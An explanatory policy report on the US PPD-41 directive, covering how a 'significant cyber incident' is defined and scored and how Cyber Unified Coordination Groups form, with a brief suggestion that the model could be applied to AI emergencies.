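# The US "significant cyber incident" threshold under PPD-41 as a model for AI emergencies

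## Federal cyber response before 2016

Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41) sets out how US federal agencies should work together when a cyber incident hits the country. President Barack Obama signed it on July 26, 2016, and the White House published the text as *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016). Its general principles apply to any cyber incident, but its more extensive arrangements are reserved for a "significant cyber incident", roughly one likely to do demonstrable harm to national interests such as security, the economy or public health. For these incidents, agencies coordinate through a temporary body, the Cyber Unified Coordination Group (Cyber UCG), which can also include companies, state governments and foreign partners.

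PPD-41 grants no new powers and contains no formal declaration of emergency. Both facts matter to anyone who wants to use it as a model for another kind of emergency.

### What a presidential directive can and cannot do

A presidential directive is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. The Constitution does not mention such documents, but presidents have issued them since George Washington because they are generally considered necessary for managing the executive branch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019). Their names change with the administration. George W. Bush issued National Security Presidential Directives, Obama issued Presidential Policy Directives, and Donald Trump issued National Security Presidential Memoranda in his first term. Many directives are classified. Even an unclassified one may go only to selected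 officials, according to an expert quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *What's the Difference Between an Executive Order and a Directive?* (2013). Executive orders, by contrast, are published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The White House released PPD-41 the day Obama signed it.

The Department of Justice's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) concluded that a directive has the same legal force as an executive order, because the substance of a president's decision matters rather than the form of the document. It also concluded that a directive stays in force after the president who issued it leaves office, until a later president acts. PPD-41 therefore needed no renewal in 2017 or 2021, though any president can withdraw or rewrite it with a signature.

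Congress can pass a statute that creates powers, appropriates money and puts duties on private companies, but a president who issues a directive can only use powers that the Constitution or Congress has already supplied. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* explains this limit for executive orders. PPD-41 stayed well within it, stating that nothing in the directive "alters, supersedes, or limits the authorities of Federal agencies". It also did not require companies to do anything. In a letter on the day of the signing, two Department of Homeland Security (DHS) officials, Phyllis Schneck and Andy Ozment, asked companies to keep reporting incidents and added that this was voluntary.

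When the president declares an emergency, usually by proclamation, the declaration activates powers that Congress wrote into other laws for such occasions. When officials judge an incident significant under PPD-41, people from several agencies start working as a group, but each agency's legal powers stay the same.

### The agencies and committees

The National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for security and foreign policy, is at the top. The Principals Committee, made up of cabinet secretaries and agency heads, and the Deputies Committee, made up of their deputies, do much of its work. Below them, the Cyber Response Group (CRG), a standing group of officials from across the government, works on cyber policy.

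The operational work falls to three agencies. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), part of the Department of Justice, investigates the attacker. DHS helps the victim. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, provides intelligence about the threat. Schneck and Ozment compared the first two roles to the response to a burning building, whose owner wants firefighters and, if the fire looks suspicious, the police as well. In this comparison, DHS's cyber center was the firefighter, and the police were the FBI and two law enforcement arms of DHS, the Secret Service and Homeland Security Investigations. During a significant incident, the two DHS agencies were to coordinate their investigations with an FBI-led task force.

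PPD-41 assigns the work of limiting the damage from an incident to the National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center, a round-the-clock watch center in DHS. The center opened on October 30, 2009, according to Nextgov's *DHS completes draft of plan on how to respond to a national cyberattack* (2009). In 2018 Congress turned the part of DHS that housed it into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), so the directive's references to the center now apply to CISA. When the government formed a Cyber UCG over a large breach of federal agencies in December 2020, CISA served in it with the FBI and ODNI, according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Government Coordinating Critical Response to Recent Hack*.

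No one in this arrangement commands the others. At a congressional hearing after Obama left office, a senator complained that each witness was responsible for part of the cyber mission and that "none of them is accountable for addressing cyber in its entirety".

The remaining actors are federal departments that specialize in critical infrastructure, meaning systems and assets so vital that their loss would seriously damage national security, the economy, or public health and safety. Federal policy sorts this infrastructure into 16 sectors. *Newly Released National Cyber Incident Response Plan*, from NACCHO, an association of local health officials, gives the same count. The sectors are chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defense industry, emergency services, energy, financial services, food and agriculture, government facilities, healthcare,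 information technology, nuclear power, transportation, and water. Each has at least one federal department that knows it best, such as the Department of Energy for energy or the Treasury for financial services. PPD-41 calls these departments sector-specific agencies, but Congress has since renamed them Sector Risk Management Agencies. They join a Cyber UCG when an incident affects their sector.

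Calling something critical infrastructure does not bring it under federal control. When asked at a conference in September 2016 whether voting systems should get the label, Ozment said that it would let his department offer more help, but that "it doesn't put DHS in charge," as CyberWire reported in *Watchers* (2016).

### Coordination groups from 2004 to 2010

In December 2004, more than a decade before PPD-41, the national disaster plan gained a chapter on cyber incidents, DHS's *Cyber Incident Annex*. It provided for a National Cyber Response Coordination Group, a forum of senior officials from the agencies that investigate, defend against or clean up after cyberattacks. The group was to meet when a cyber-related "Incident of National Significance" was imminent or under way, and the Secretary of Homeland Security decided which incidents qualified. The Departments of Defense, Homeland Security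 and Justice shared the coordinating role. DHS acknowledged that federal authority over cyberspace was limited because private companies owned and ran most of it.

In January 2008, Bush included the group in a top-secret directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Directive/NSPD-54* (2008), which the government later declassified in part. Paragraph 13 describes the same membership in almost the same words, but it has the group convene "in the event of a cyber incident", which the directive defined to cover any attempted or successful access to data without lawful authority. Read literally, this would have kept the group in session permanently. The paragraph no longer set a threshold, though officials may have applied one in practice.

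The 2004 annex mentioned "significant cyber incidents" in passing. In 2009, a review that Obama ordered soon after taking office called for a framework for coordinated responses to them, according to DHS's *Preventing and Defending Against Cyber Attacks*. DHS responded in September 2010 with an interim *National Cyber Incident Response Plan*, which defined a significant cyber incident as "a set of conditions in the cyber domain that requires increased national coordination". This definition is nearly circular, because the label was supposed to trigger that coordination. The plan set a more concrete threshold with a four-level alert scale, on which 1 was the worst. National coordination began at level 2, "Substantial", when critical functions were failing or about to fail with moderate to significant consequences.

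The 2010 plan also had a Cyber UCG, but unlike the later one, it was a permanent committee, chaired by a DHS assistant secretary. Its senior officials met at least four times a year and its staff at least monthly, on the theory that people cooperate better in a crisis if they already know each other. At alert level 2, the assistant secretary picked a smaller team from its members, always including officials from defense, law enforcement, intelligence and the private sector. The team stood down once it had met its goals and the alert level had dropped back to 3.

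PPD-41 made the Cyber UCG a temporary body for one incident, moved leadership from a single DHS official to three agencies, and changed the test from the general level of national risk to the harm a particular incident was likely to do. But its list of harms clearly draws on the earlier alert scale, which was to focus on incidents affecting national security, public health and safety, the economy, and public confidence. PPD-41 includes all four, along with foreign relations and civil liberties. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2023) confirms that the plan written under PPD-41 kept key concepts from the interim version.

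The other model for PPD-41 was disaster relief. After a hurricane, senior officials from the agencies with a stake in the response meet in a unified coordination group (UCG) to agree on priorities, while each agency keeps command of its own people. A White House *FACT SHEET* (2016) described the Cyber UCG as "similar in concept" to these groups, and Schneck and Ozment likened their center's role to that of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). PPD-41 adopted the coordination group but has no equivalent of the president's major disaster declaration, which releases federal money under a standing law.

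### Sony Pictures and the Office of Personnel Management

On November 24, 2014, computers at Sony Pictures played the sound of gunshots when employees turned them on. A group calling itself Guardians of Peace had broken into the film studio's network, copied its data and then wiped 837 of its 1,555 servers, according to *Cybersecurity "Lanes in the Road" for the Department of Homeland Security* (Shaffer, 2016). Over the next three weeks, the attackers published unreleased films, salaries, private emails and more than 47,000 Social Security numbers. They also threatened a September 11-style attack if Sony released *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader.

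The investigation of the Sony Pictures hack went fairly well. Sony told the FBI within a couple of hours, agents from Los Angeles started work, and on December 19 the FBI publicly blamed North Korea. But the FBI withheld information from Sony and gave it no advice on how to respond, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account that Nusca (2015) summarized in *Sony, FBI weren't on same page during Sony Pictures hack*. Theater owners asked DHS for guidance and got almost none. Federal officials told them there was no threat while admitting that they did not know. So the theaters refused to show the film, Sony then delayed it, and the White House felt it had to defend free speech in public, each without properly consulting the others. By then the White House was calling the breach a "serious national security matter", as the Council on Foreign Relations noted. The administration took nearly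 six weeks to respond, and FedScoop quoted a critic who saw the delay as evidence that there was no national doctrine.

Shaffer, a Navy lieutenant who finished his master's thesis a month before PPD-41 appeared, used the Sony attack to test whether federal roles made sense. He concluded that the FBI was ready to investigate such an attack and the Secret Service was not. He also complained more broadly that when roles are blurred, sometimes several agencies commit resources to one problem with little communication, and sometimes no agency responds because none knows it is responsible. The Sony attack is decent evidence for this complaint because no agency had the clear job of helping the victim and warning the businesses around it, though nobody seriously doubted who should hunt the attackers.

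The breach of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the federal government's personnel records, is weaker evidence. In June 2015, OPM disclosed that intruders might have taken personal data on about 4.2 million current and former federal employees. Later that month, it reported a second theft, from its background investigation files, which exposed sensitive information on 21.5 million people. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2015) records that OPM then drew criticism for its security and its handling of the intrusions, and that its director stepped down.

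Yet several parts of the government had done roughly what they were supposed to do. A DHS team contacted OPM in March 2014 with a third party's report, according to ODNI's case study *Office of Personnel Management*. DHS also gave OPM a mitigation plan that year. In November 2014, according to testimony at a congressional hearing, OPM's inspector general recommended that the agency shut down every system without a valid security authorization. A DHS detection system also helped find the intrusion. ODNI blamed poor security and weak management inside OPM. A coordination group might have improved the response to such a breach, but it could hardly have made up for years of neglected security.

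Until 2015, no single office was responsible for combining intelligence about cyber threats, as Lisa Monaco, Obama's homeland security adviser, acknowledged. In a February 2015 speech, she announced a Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center under ODNI, modeled on the National Counterterrorism Center (Poplin 2015, *Lisa Monaco Announces New Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center*). PPD-41 later made the new center the intelligence lead.

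Monaco also announced PPD-41, presenting it as the answer to a question officials kept hearing from companies and citizens: "In the wake of an attack, who do I call for help?" Her speech, Monaco (2016), *Remarks by APHSCT Lisa O. Monaco at the International Conference on Cyber Security*, mentions Sony and OPM among the incidents that showed the need to be ready to respond. Federal News Network judged that the directive mostly codified existing initiatives. That seems fair. If the problem was that nobody could tell which agency did what, then writing down each agency's role was a large part of the remedy.

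Ten years later, the US government faces incidents caused by AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own by operating software. Its main testing center for AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. Under PPD-41, when a cyber incident reaches a threshold of harm, the government forms a coordination group whose members keep their existing powers. Some people want the same arrangement for AI events, including those that are not cyber incidents. An AI event is one in which an AI system's misuse, failure, theft, capability or autonomous action causes or threatens serious harm.

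## 2016: what counts as a significant cyber incident

PPD-41 first defines cyber incidents, then defines significant cyber incidents as a subset of them.

### The definition of a cyber incident

PPD-41, as published by the White House, defines a cyber incident as an event that happens on a computer network, or by means of one, and "actually or imminently jeopardizes" computers, communications systems, the data they hold or the infrastructure they control. The danger can be to their confidentiality, integrity or availability. In computer security, integrity means that data and systems are free of tampering, confidentiality means that outsiders cannot see them, and availability means that they work when people need them.

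The network requirement excludes a bombing that destroys a data center, even though nobody can use its computers afterward, because the explosion did not happen on or through a network. It also excludes the theft of a hard drive by a burglar who breaks into an office. The harm can still be physical. Someone who logs in from abroad and opens the gates of a dam has caused a cyber incident, because computers control the gates.

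The definition does not require an attacker. It covers any "event", and PPD-41's opening paragraph lists malfunction, human error and acts of nature alongside malicious activity as dangers to the country's infrastructure. The 2014 law on federal information security, quoted in CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, defines an incident partly as jeopardy "without lawful authority", but PPD-41 has no such phrase. A faulty software update that disabled computers across the country would therefore fit PPD-41's wording. The rest of the directive still mostly assumes an attacker. For example, it puts the FBI in charge of threat response because significant incidents "will often involve at least the possibility of a nation-state actor".

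"Jeopardizes" sets a low bar because an event only has to create danger. An intruder who controls a water utility's computers has jeopardized them even before touching a pump. "Imminently" lowers the bar further by including attacks that have not begun, though PPD-41 does not define how soon an attack must be to count as imminent.

Under the definition, a cyber incident "may include a vulnerability" in a system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its setup, if a "threat source" could exploit it. A vulnerability fits awkwardly here because it is a condition rather than an event. But the clause means that if researchers find a serious flaw in software that half the country's hospitals run, agencies can treat it as a cyber incident before any criminal has used it. Nearly every computer system has vulnerabilities, and PPD-41 gives no criterion for choosing which ones to treat this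 way, so agencies have to rely on the second definition to filter them.

### What makes an incident significant

Under PPD-41, a cyber incident is significant if it is "likely to result in demonstrable harm" to any of six interests. Three belong to the country as a whole: its economy, its foreign relations and its national security. The other three belong to the American people: their health and safety, their civil liberties and public confidence.

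"Likely" makes the test a prediction, so officials can apply it before any harm occurs. PPD-41 does not attach a probability to the word, which matters most when intruders have gained access but have not yet attacked. In January 2024 Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, told a House committee that Chinese hackers, including a group known as Volt Typhoon, were "burrowing deep into our critical infrastructure" to prepare for destructive attacks in a major crisis or conflict. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft for public comment, quotes her testimony. The hackers had plainly put those systems in jeopardy, but officials could disagree about whether harm was likely. One could argue that a rival's foothold in the power grid already damages national security, and another that the destructive attacks depended on a crisis that might never come.

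"Demonstrable" means that someone must be able to show the harm, so it concerns evidence more than size. It excludes speculation about vague future damage but does little to exclude minor incidents, since a small harm can be quite easy to show.

The list of interests is broad, but it leaves out harm to a single entity. PPD-41's introduction includes incidents with significant impacts on "an entity" among those that need a special approach, but the definition does not. A cyberattack that bankrupts a mid-sized company is therefore not significant unless the damage reaches the wider economy or another listed interest. "Public confidence" is a much looser criterion. The directive does not specify whether this means confidence in banks, elections, the internet in general or something else, and an attack that does little technical damage can still reduce public confidence.

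PPD-41 also counts a "group of related cyber incidents" as significant if together they are likely to cause the harm it specifies, even when none would qualify alone. This could cover one gang robbing hundreds of small firms through the same flaw. The directive does not define "related", so officials have to decide whether a shared attacker, technique or piece of software is enough.

### No numbers, no decider, no deadline, no declaration

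PPD-41 sets no numerical threshold, such as an amount of money lost, a number of people affected or hours of disruption. It lists who can form a Cyber UCG but not who decides that an incident is significant, and it sets no deadline for that decision. It also does not require any official to sign a finding, publish a notice or tell the affected entity that its incident is significant.

Later plans partly filled the second gap. Under the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* that DHS published in December 2016, three federal centers jointly assess an incident's severity: DHS's cyber center, a national investigative task force that works with the FBI, and ODNI's Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center. DHS may also consult companies in the affected sector, and the affected entity can give its own view of the severity.

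The 2024 draft moved the decision up to the White House level, where the agencies in the Cyber Response Group set the severity by consensus. If they disagree, the National Security Council sets it. They are to consider the impact on the nation, threat intelligence, the expertise of the department that knows the sector and the "geopolitical context". The last factor implies that the same intrusion could rank higher during a standoff with the country behind it. CISA's *NCIRP Background* states that the 2016 plan stays in effect until the agency finishes the update. Neither version sets a deadline for rating an incident.

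Incidents on the federal government's own systems follow a separate process. The 2014 law told the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, to define a "major incident". The affected agency decides whether an incident is major and, if it is, must tell Congress within seven days. Every major incident also counts as significant under PPD-41. There is no equivalent process for a private hospital or bank. CIRCIA's later test for a "substantial" incident determines what companies must report, not whether the incident is significant.

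### The severity schema

The White House released a six-level severity schema with PPD-41. According to *Annex B* of the 2016 plan, the schema was meant to give agencies a common view of how severe an incident is, how urgently they must respond, how senior the coordinating officials should be and how much to invest in the response.

| Level | Name and color | Wording, in brief | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
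| 0 | Baseline (white) | "Unsubstantiated or inconsequential event" | No |
| 1 | Low (green) | "Unlikely to impact" any of the six interests | No |
| 2 | Medium (yellow) | "May impact" any of them | No |
| 3 | High (orange) | "Likely to result in a demonstrable impact" on any of them | Yes |
| 4 | Severe (red) | "Likely to result in a significant impact" on any of them except public confidence | Yes |
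| 5 | Emergency (black) | "Imminent threat" to wide-scale critical infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or American lives | Yes |

In the schema, incidents are "significant" from level 3 up. The level 3 wording nearly repeats PPD-41's definition, with "impact" in place of "harm", so it doesn't make the threshold more precise. The schema does add descriptions of the levels above and below it. An incident that "may" affect public safety is at level 2, and one that is "likely" to affect it is at level 3, so whether an incident counts as significant can depend on which word an official thinks fits better.

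The likely impact has to be "significant" only at level 4, so a level 3 incident can be a significant cyber incident without being likely to have a significant impact. The label can mislead anyone who hasn't read the table. Level 4 also omits public confidence, so an incident that harms only public confidence can't be rated above level 3.

CISA describes the schema as a "qualitative baseline" for discussion, and the agencies did not intend its levels as measurements. CISA also notes that a severity rating in one sector may not match the rating in another. Many of the departments that oversee critical infrastructure have written their own versions of the schema since 2016.

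### The scoring system

There is also a formula. The National Cyber Incident Scoring System, which CISA took over from DHS's cyber center, combines eight factors:

- Functional impact: how badly the incident disrupts services.
- Information impact: what kind of data the victim has lost or the attacker has destroyed.
- Recoverability: how predictable the recovery is, and whether the victim needs outside help.
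- Location of observed activity: how deep in the network the trouble is, from its outer edge to safety systems such as fire suppression.
- Observed activity: what the attacker has done so far.
- Actor characterization: what type of attacker is responsible.
- Cross-sector dependency: how much other sectors rely on the affected one.
- Potential impact: the national effect if the affected entity lost all service.

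When a federal agency reports an incident, it supplies the facts about its own systems. CISA analysts rate the actor, the cross-sector dependency and the potential impact, and send the agency a risk rating within an hour of receiving the report. Private companies can also report incidents, but the guidelines do not require them to.

Each possible answer has a score and each factor has a weight. The system multiplies every answer's score by the weight of its factor and takes the weighted average, which comes out between 0 and 100, as *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* explains in its account of the American approach. In symbols, with *s* for a score and *w* for a weight:

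Total = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈s₈) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₈)

The total then corresponds to a priority level. The levels have the same names and colors as the schema's, except that the scoring system splits the baseline in two, adding a blue "minor" category above the white one.

The government does not publish its weights. US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* lets anyone try the method, but its values are "notional" and differ from the internal ones. The weights, scores and cutoffs in the following example are therefore assumptions.

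### A worked example: ransomware in a hospital network

Suppose a criminal gang breaks into a network of six hospitals in one region. It copies patient records, encrypts the servers and demands a ransom. Doctors cannot open charts, ambulances take emergency patients elsewhere, and nobody can predict when the systems will be back.

| Factor | Answer | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
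| Functional impact | Critical services denied | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Observed activity | Attacker has encrypted servers | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Location | Systems that manage the business network | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| Actor | Criminal gang | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| Information impact | Breach of private data | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| Recoverability | Extended, with outside help | 70 | 10% | 7 |
| Cross-sector dependency | Fairly low | 30 | 10% | 3 |
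| Potential impact | Mostly regional | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| **Total** | | | **100%** | **57** |

If "High" starts at 50 and "Severe" at 65, the attack ranks as High. High is level 3, so the attack is a significant cyber incident.

If the system gave more weight to national consequences, by moving ten percentage points from functional impact to potential impact, functional impact would contribute 10 points instead of 20, and potential impact 6 instead of 4. The total would fall to 49, which is Medium and not significant, though nothing in the hospitals would have changed. If the gang then posted the patient records online, the recoverability score would rise from 70 to 100, because CISA's guidelines give public posting of stolen sensitive data as an example of an incident that is "not recoverable". The emergency rooms would be no worse off, but the total would rise to 52 and the attack would be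 significant again.

PPD-41's wording does not settle the case either, and both answers are defensible. Patients who miss urgent treatment suffer demonstrable harm, and the definition lists public health and safety. But it refers to the health and safety "of the American people", and six hospitals serve a small share of them. The definition sets no minimum number of people, so harm to one region could count, though the schema describes severity from a national perspective, which suggests it might not.

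Averaging also gives too low a score to some incidents that PPD-41 plainly covers. For example, an unexploited flaw in software that every American hospital uses has caused no outage or data loss, and there is no attacker to characterize. Under the first set of weights above, the flaw could score at most 30, well below the threshold, even with the highest marks for cross-sector dependency and potential impact. Under PPD-41, officials can treat it as a cyber incident because of the vulnerability clause, and the word "likely" in the definition lets them call it significant.

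Groups of incidents raise a similar problem. The security company LIFARS (2018) noted that the scoring system did not account for several compromises at once and left staff to adjust for them. If the gang hit ten hospital networks in a week, each attack might score 49. *Quantifying the Severity of a Cybersecurity Incident for Incident Reporting*, a paper in MIT's repository, proposes a scale that gives each reporting organization a single score, then aggregates the scores into a rating for the whole incident.

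The score is best used to help sort a long queue of reports. It has some value because analysts have to consider the same eight factors each time, but it cannot replace the judgment that PPD-41 leaves to officials.

### Is the test too vague?

The main criticism of the threshold came within a year, when University of Maryland researchers Harry and Gallagher objected in *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2017) that PPD-41 gave agencies no standard way to place an incident on the scale. They argued that if officials had to improvise a rating every time, confusion would slow the response that the directive was supposed to speed up. They also looked at the new reporting rules, under which federal agencies answer questions about an incident's functional impact, information impact and recovery. They thought the questions were useful but still left agencies to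 answer subjectively.

Harry and Gallagher's best example is the Sony attack. An official who saw damage only to the studio's finances and reputation could put it at level 1. Someone who considered the threats against theaters an assault on free speech could put it at level 3, because civil liberties are on the list. The choice between those levels decides whether the attack counts as significant, because the threshold lies between them. The attack could have reached level 4 if the United States had retaliated with force and North Korea had responded, but neither happened. The Obama White House treated the hack as a serious national security matter, while Harry and Gallagher thought it had harmed the company but not national security.

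They also pointed out that the schema links severity to the kind of action an attacker takes, though the same action can have very different results. Destroying computer hardware ranks high on the scale, which makes sense for an attack on an electric utility, but the federal government would have little interest in the same attack on a youth soccer league.

Harry and Gallagher proposed an index that rates a disruptive attack by its scope, magnitude and duration. They applied it to a survey of 3,900 attacks that had flooded companies' websites or servers with traffic, and found only five severe enough to be a priority for prevention and perhaps to warrant government involvement. Officials using such an index would probably agree with each other more often, partly because it measures only disruption inside the affected organization, which is easier to judge than wider effects. Harry and Gallagher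 left effects on customers, the wider economy and the environment outside the scope of their paper, but PPD-41's definition is almost entirely about those effects.

Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre has a scale that tries to measure wider effects, using factors such as the affected population and the financial impact (IT Brew, 2025). The scale is meant to tell the public which events a group of experts considers most serious, so scoring can wait until the figures are in. Agencies deciding whether to work together on an ongoing attack usually have to decide sooner.

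The main argument for a loose test is that officials may have to rate an incident before they know how much harm it will do. The White House's *FACT SHEET Presidential Policy Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) notes that no two incidents are the same and that important facts, including who is responsible, may be unknown at first. The administration therefore allowed agencies to rate severity using credible reports of a threat as well as malicious activity they had already observed. A threshold of, say, $1 billion in losses would be clearer, but officials could not apply it with confidence until the damage was done. In the hospital attack, for example, nobody would know on the first morning how many patients would be harmed.

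Timothy Edgar, who directed law and policy in Brown University's cybersecurity program, called dividing incidents into levels "of limited use" in remarks that Risk and Resilience Hub republished. He advised against spending much time on whether an incident is "a three or a five". That advice is sound for those two levels, since both count as significant. The choice between a two and a three is harder to dismiss, because an incident must reach level three to count as significant.

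PPD-41 also grants no new powers, so officials who overrate an incident mostly waste their colleagues' time. This makes a vague test much easier to accept than it would be if the label let the government spend emergency money or give orders to companies.

The argument for acting early justifies the word "likely" and the absence of fixed damage figures, but not the failure to specify who decides and by when. Vague wording helps officials who want to act early and equally helps those who would rather leave an awkward incident alone. They can rate it level 2 or not rate it at all, and because nobody has to record or announce the decision, outsiders may never learn that one was needed. A directive could keep the same open-ended test of harm and still require a named official to apply it within a day or two and write down the reasons.

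## 2016: how a Cyber Unified Coordination Group is formed and what it can do

The White House's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), the official printing of PPD-41, sets out all the rules for forming a Cyber UCG in one paragraph. Agencies can form a group only for a significant cyber incident, but there are several ways to form one.

| Who acts | What happens | Does anyone have a choice? |
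|---|---|---|
| Principals Committee | Directs that a group form | Yes |
| Deputies Committee | Directs that a group form | Yes |
| Cyber Response Group | Directs that a group form | Yes |
| Two or more agencies that generally take part in the CRG | Request a group | Yes, but once they ask, a group must form |
| No one | A significant incident affects an infrastructure operator on a Homeland Security list | No |

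### Orders and requests

The CRG is the most junior of the three White House bodies, so a group can form without a meeting of cabinet secretaries or their deputies. In December 2020 the National Security Council decided to form a group over the breach of federal agencies, according to PubKGroup's *NSC Invokes 2016 Directive to Respond to SolarWinds Hack*.

Agencies can also start a group themselves. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) lists the usual members of the CRG, including the Departments of State, the Treasury, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the FBI, the Secret Service, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. If the Treasury and the FBI both asked for a group to handle an attack on banks, PPD-41's wording would entitle them to one, and it gives the White House no veto. The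 wording doesn't specify whether two members from the same department, such as the FBI and the Justice Department itself, would be enough.

DHS's 2016 response plan added that agencies should base a request to form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group on how they rate the incident on the severity schema. In CISA's 2024 draft update, officials also consider the incident's scale, how many agencies it involves and how complicated the coordination will be. They may decide that some "other coordinating mechanism" would be enough.

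### The automatic route

A group must form when a significant cyber incident affects certain owners or operators of critical infrastructure. The Secretary of Homeland Security identifies these owners and operators as those where a cyber incident could plausibly cause catastrophic regional or national harm to health, safety, the economy or national security.

The Secretary applies the catastrophe test to the infrastructure in advance, so the incident itself does not have to threaten a catastrophe. If thieves copied customer records from a bank on the Secretary's list, and officials judged the theft significant because it damaged public confidence, a group would have to form even if the bank's payment systems were working normally.

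Even so, this route is not fully automatic, because the obligation does not apply if officials rate an incident at level 2 of the schema.

The 2024 draft may require another decision by the Secretary. Under the draft, a group forms when the Secretary "makes a determination" under this part of PPD-41, whereas the directive only has the Secretary identify the operators. The draft quotes the original wording in a footnote, so CISA may not have intended a change. But if the Secretary must make a new finding during each incident, the only mandatory route to forming a group becomes discretionary.

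### How the Secretary draws up the list

The list comes from section 9 of Executive Order 13636, the White House's *Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2013), which Obama signed that February. The order gave the Secretary 150 days to identify the infrastructure, using "consistent, objective criteria" and advice from companies, state governments, outside experts and the federal departments with expertise in each sector. The Secretary must review the list every year and send it to the president.

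DHS tells the owners and operators confidentially that they are on the list and why, and they can ask the Secretary to reconsider. Confidentiality makes sense because a public list would show attackers what to target. It also means outsiders usually cannot check whether an incident should have triggered a group.

The order forbids the Secretary to list commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services. An attack on a program therefore does not trigger the automatic route merely because the program is widely used. The attack could trigger that route if the attackers used the program to get into a listed power company.

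DHS's *Support to Critical Infrastructure at Greatest Risk ("Section 9 Report") Summary* (2018) described the results of meetings with the listed companies. Its recommendations included better communication and coordination during incidents, more access to classified information and a DHS office dedicated to supporting these companies. Coordination therefore still needed improvement two years after PPD-41 had guaranteed them a coordination group in a significant incident. DHS also proposed selecting companies by the functions they perform.

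President Joe Biden changed the list in April 2024, when he told CISA to identify "systemically important entities". CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* explains that this newer list also satisfies the 2013 requirement. Biden's memorandum covers "nationally significant and cascading" harm, while PPD-41 also covers catastrophes confined to one region. For example, a dam operator whose failure would devastate a single valley fits PPD-41's wording better.

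The consultation behind the list has since become less certain. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration ended the legal framework that let companies and officials discuss infrastructure confidentially. A replacement was under consideration in early 2026.

### Who sits on the group

A Cyber UCG normally has a lead agency for each of the three lines of effort.

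| Line of effort | Lead agency | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response | Justice Department, through the FBI and the National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force | Collect evidence, identify the attacker, link related incidents, find ways to disrupt the attack |
| Asset response | DHS, through its cyber center (now CISA) | Help the victim protect its systems, find others at risk, assess whether the damage could spread |
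| Intelligence support | ODNI, through the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center | Combine and share intelligence, identify what agencies still do not know |

PPD-41 explicitly justifies only the FBI's role, on the grounds that a foreign state may be involved. The 2016 plan helps explain the choice of DHS and ODNI. DHS's cyber center already had representatives from companies, state governments and many federal agencies, so it was a natural place to organize help for victims. ODNI's center already combined analysis from the various intelligence agencies.

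That last arrangement is now in doubt. In August 2025, ODNI called its own center redundant and said it was moving the core functions to other parts of the office, for an estimated saving of $10 million a year. Current and former officials told Defense One (2025) that the center was critical for sharing cyber information within the US government and with other governments. Although PPD-41 names the center, it assigns the job to ODNI as a whole, so the group would still have an intelligence lead.

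In addition to the federal departments responsible for the affected sectors, the group can include other federal agencies, state and local governments, foreign governments, nonprofit organizations and companies if the incident calls for it. Under the 2016 plan, a state or local government is invited to join if it owns or operates critical infrastructure that the incident may affect. Otherwise it receives regular updates.

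The lead agencies change when the victim is the military or an intelligence agency. The Secretary of Defense manages the threat and asset response to incidents on the Defense Department's network, and the Director of National Intelligence does the same for the intelligence agencies' systems.

### How companies join

Under the 2016 plan, companies join the group voluntarily, and only if they have significant responsibility, capability or authority for the response to that particular incident. Contributing resources may not be enough. A member company should send someone senior enough to help set priorities, approve the group's written plan of action and commit the company's staff and equipment to it. A company whose products underpin much of the internet might join because it can reach more affected computers than any agency can. Other organizations can work alongside the group and comment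 on its plan of action without being responsible for it.

The 2024 draft gives companies a smaller role in the Cyber UCG. It describes the group as an organization of federal entities that may include outsiders "in limited circumstances", and moves most work with companies to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership that CISA runs. One argument for this is that officials can discuss classified intelligence and criminal investigations more freely among themselves. But PPD-41 presents the group as the main way both to coordinate agencies and to bring companies into the response. Splitting that work between two bodies means someone has to relay decisions from one to the other.

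### How agencies treat the victim

When the victim is a private company, the government usually leaves it to deal with its own customers, employees, lawyers and finances, while federal officials "remain cognizant" of what it is doing. When the victim is a federal agency, it has to manage these matters as a fourth line of effort.

PPD-41 also tells federal responders to protect details of the incident and sensitive company information. They should generally let the victim decide how to notify the public and other affected companies. If the government has a significant interest in making a public statement, it should coordinate with the victim as far as possible. Responders should also help the victim resume normal operations quickly, though they may have to balance this against an investigation, national security or public safety.

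These promises give companies a reason to report attacks, but they can also delay warnings, because the company with the most to lose from publicity has a lot of influence over when others learn of the attack.

### What the annex adds

The annex gives every Cyber UCG six tasks. It must:

- follow PPD-41's general principles for responding to incidents;
- bring in all the appropriate federal agencies;
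- coordinate plans and priorities for response and recovery, including contact with other countries and other sectors;
- help its members share information and intelligence quickly;
- coordinate accurate communications to affected parties and, where appropriate, the public;
- join forces with the disaster response if the incident has physical effects.

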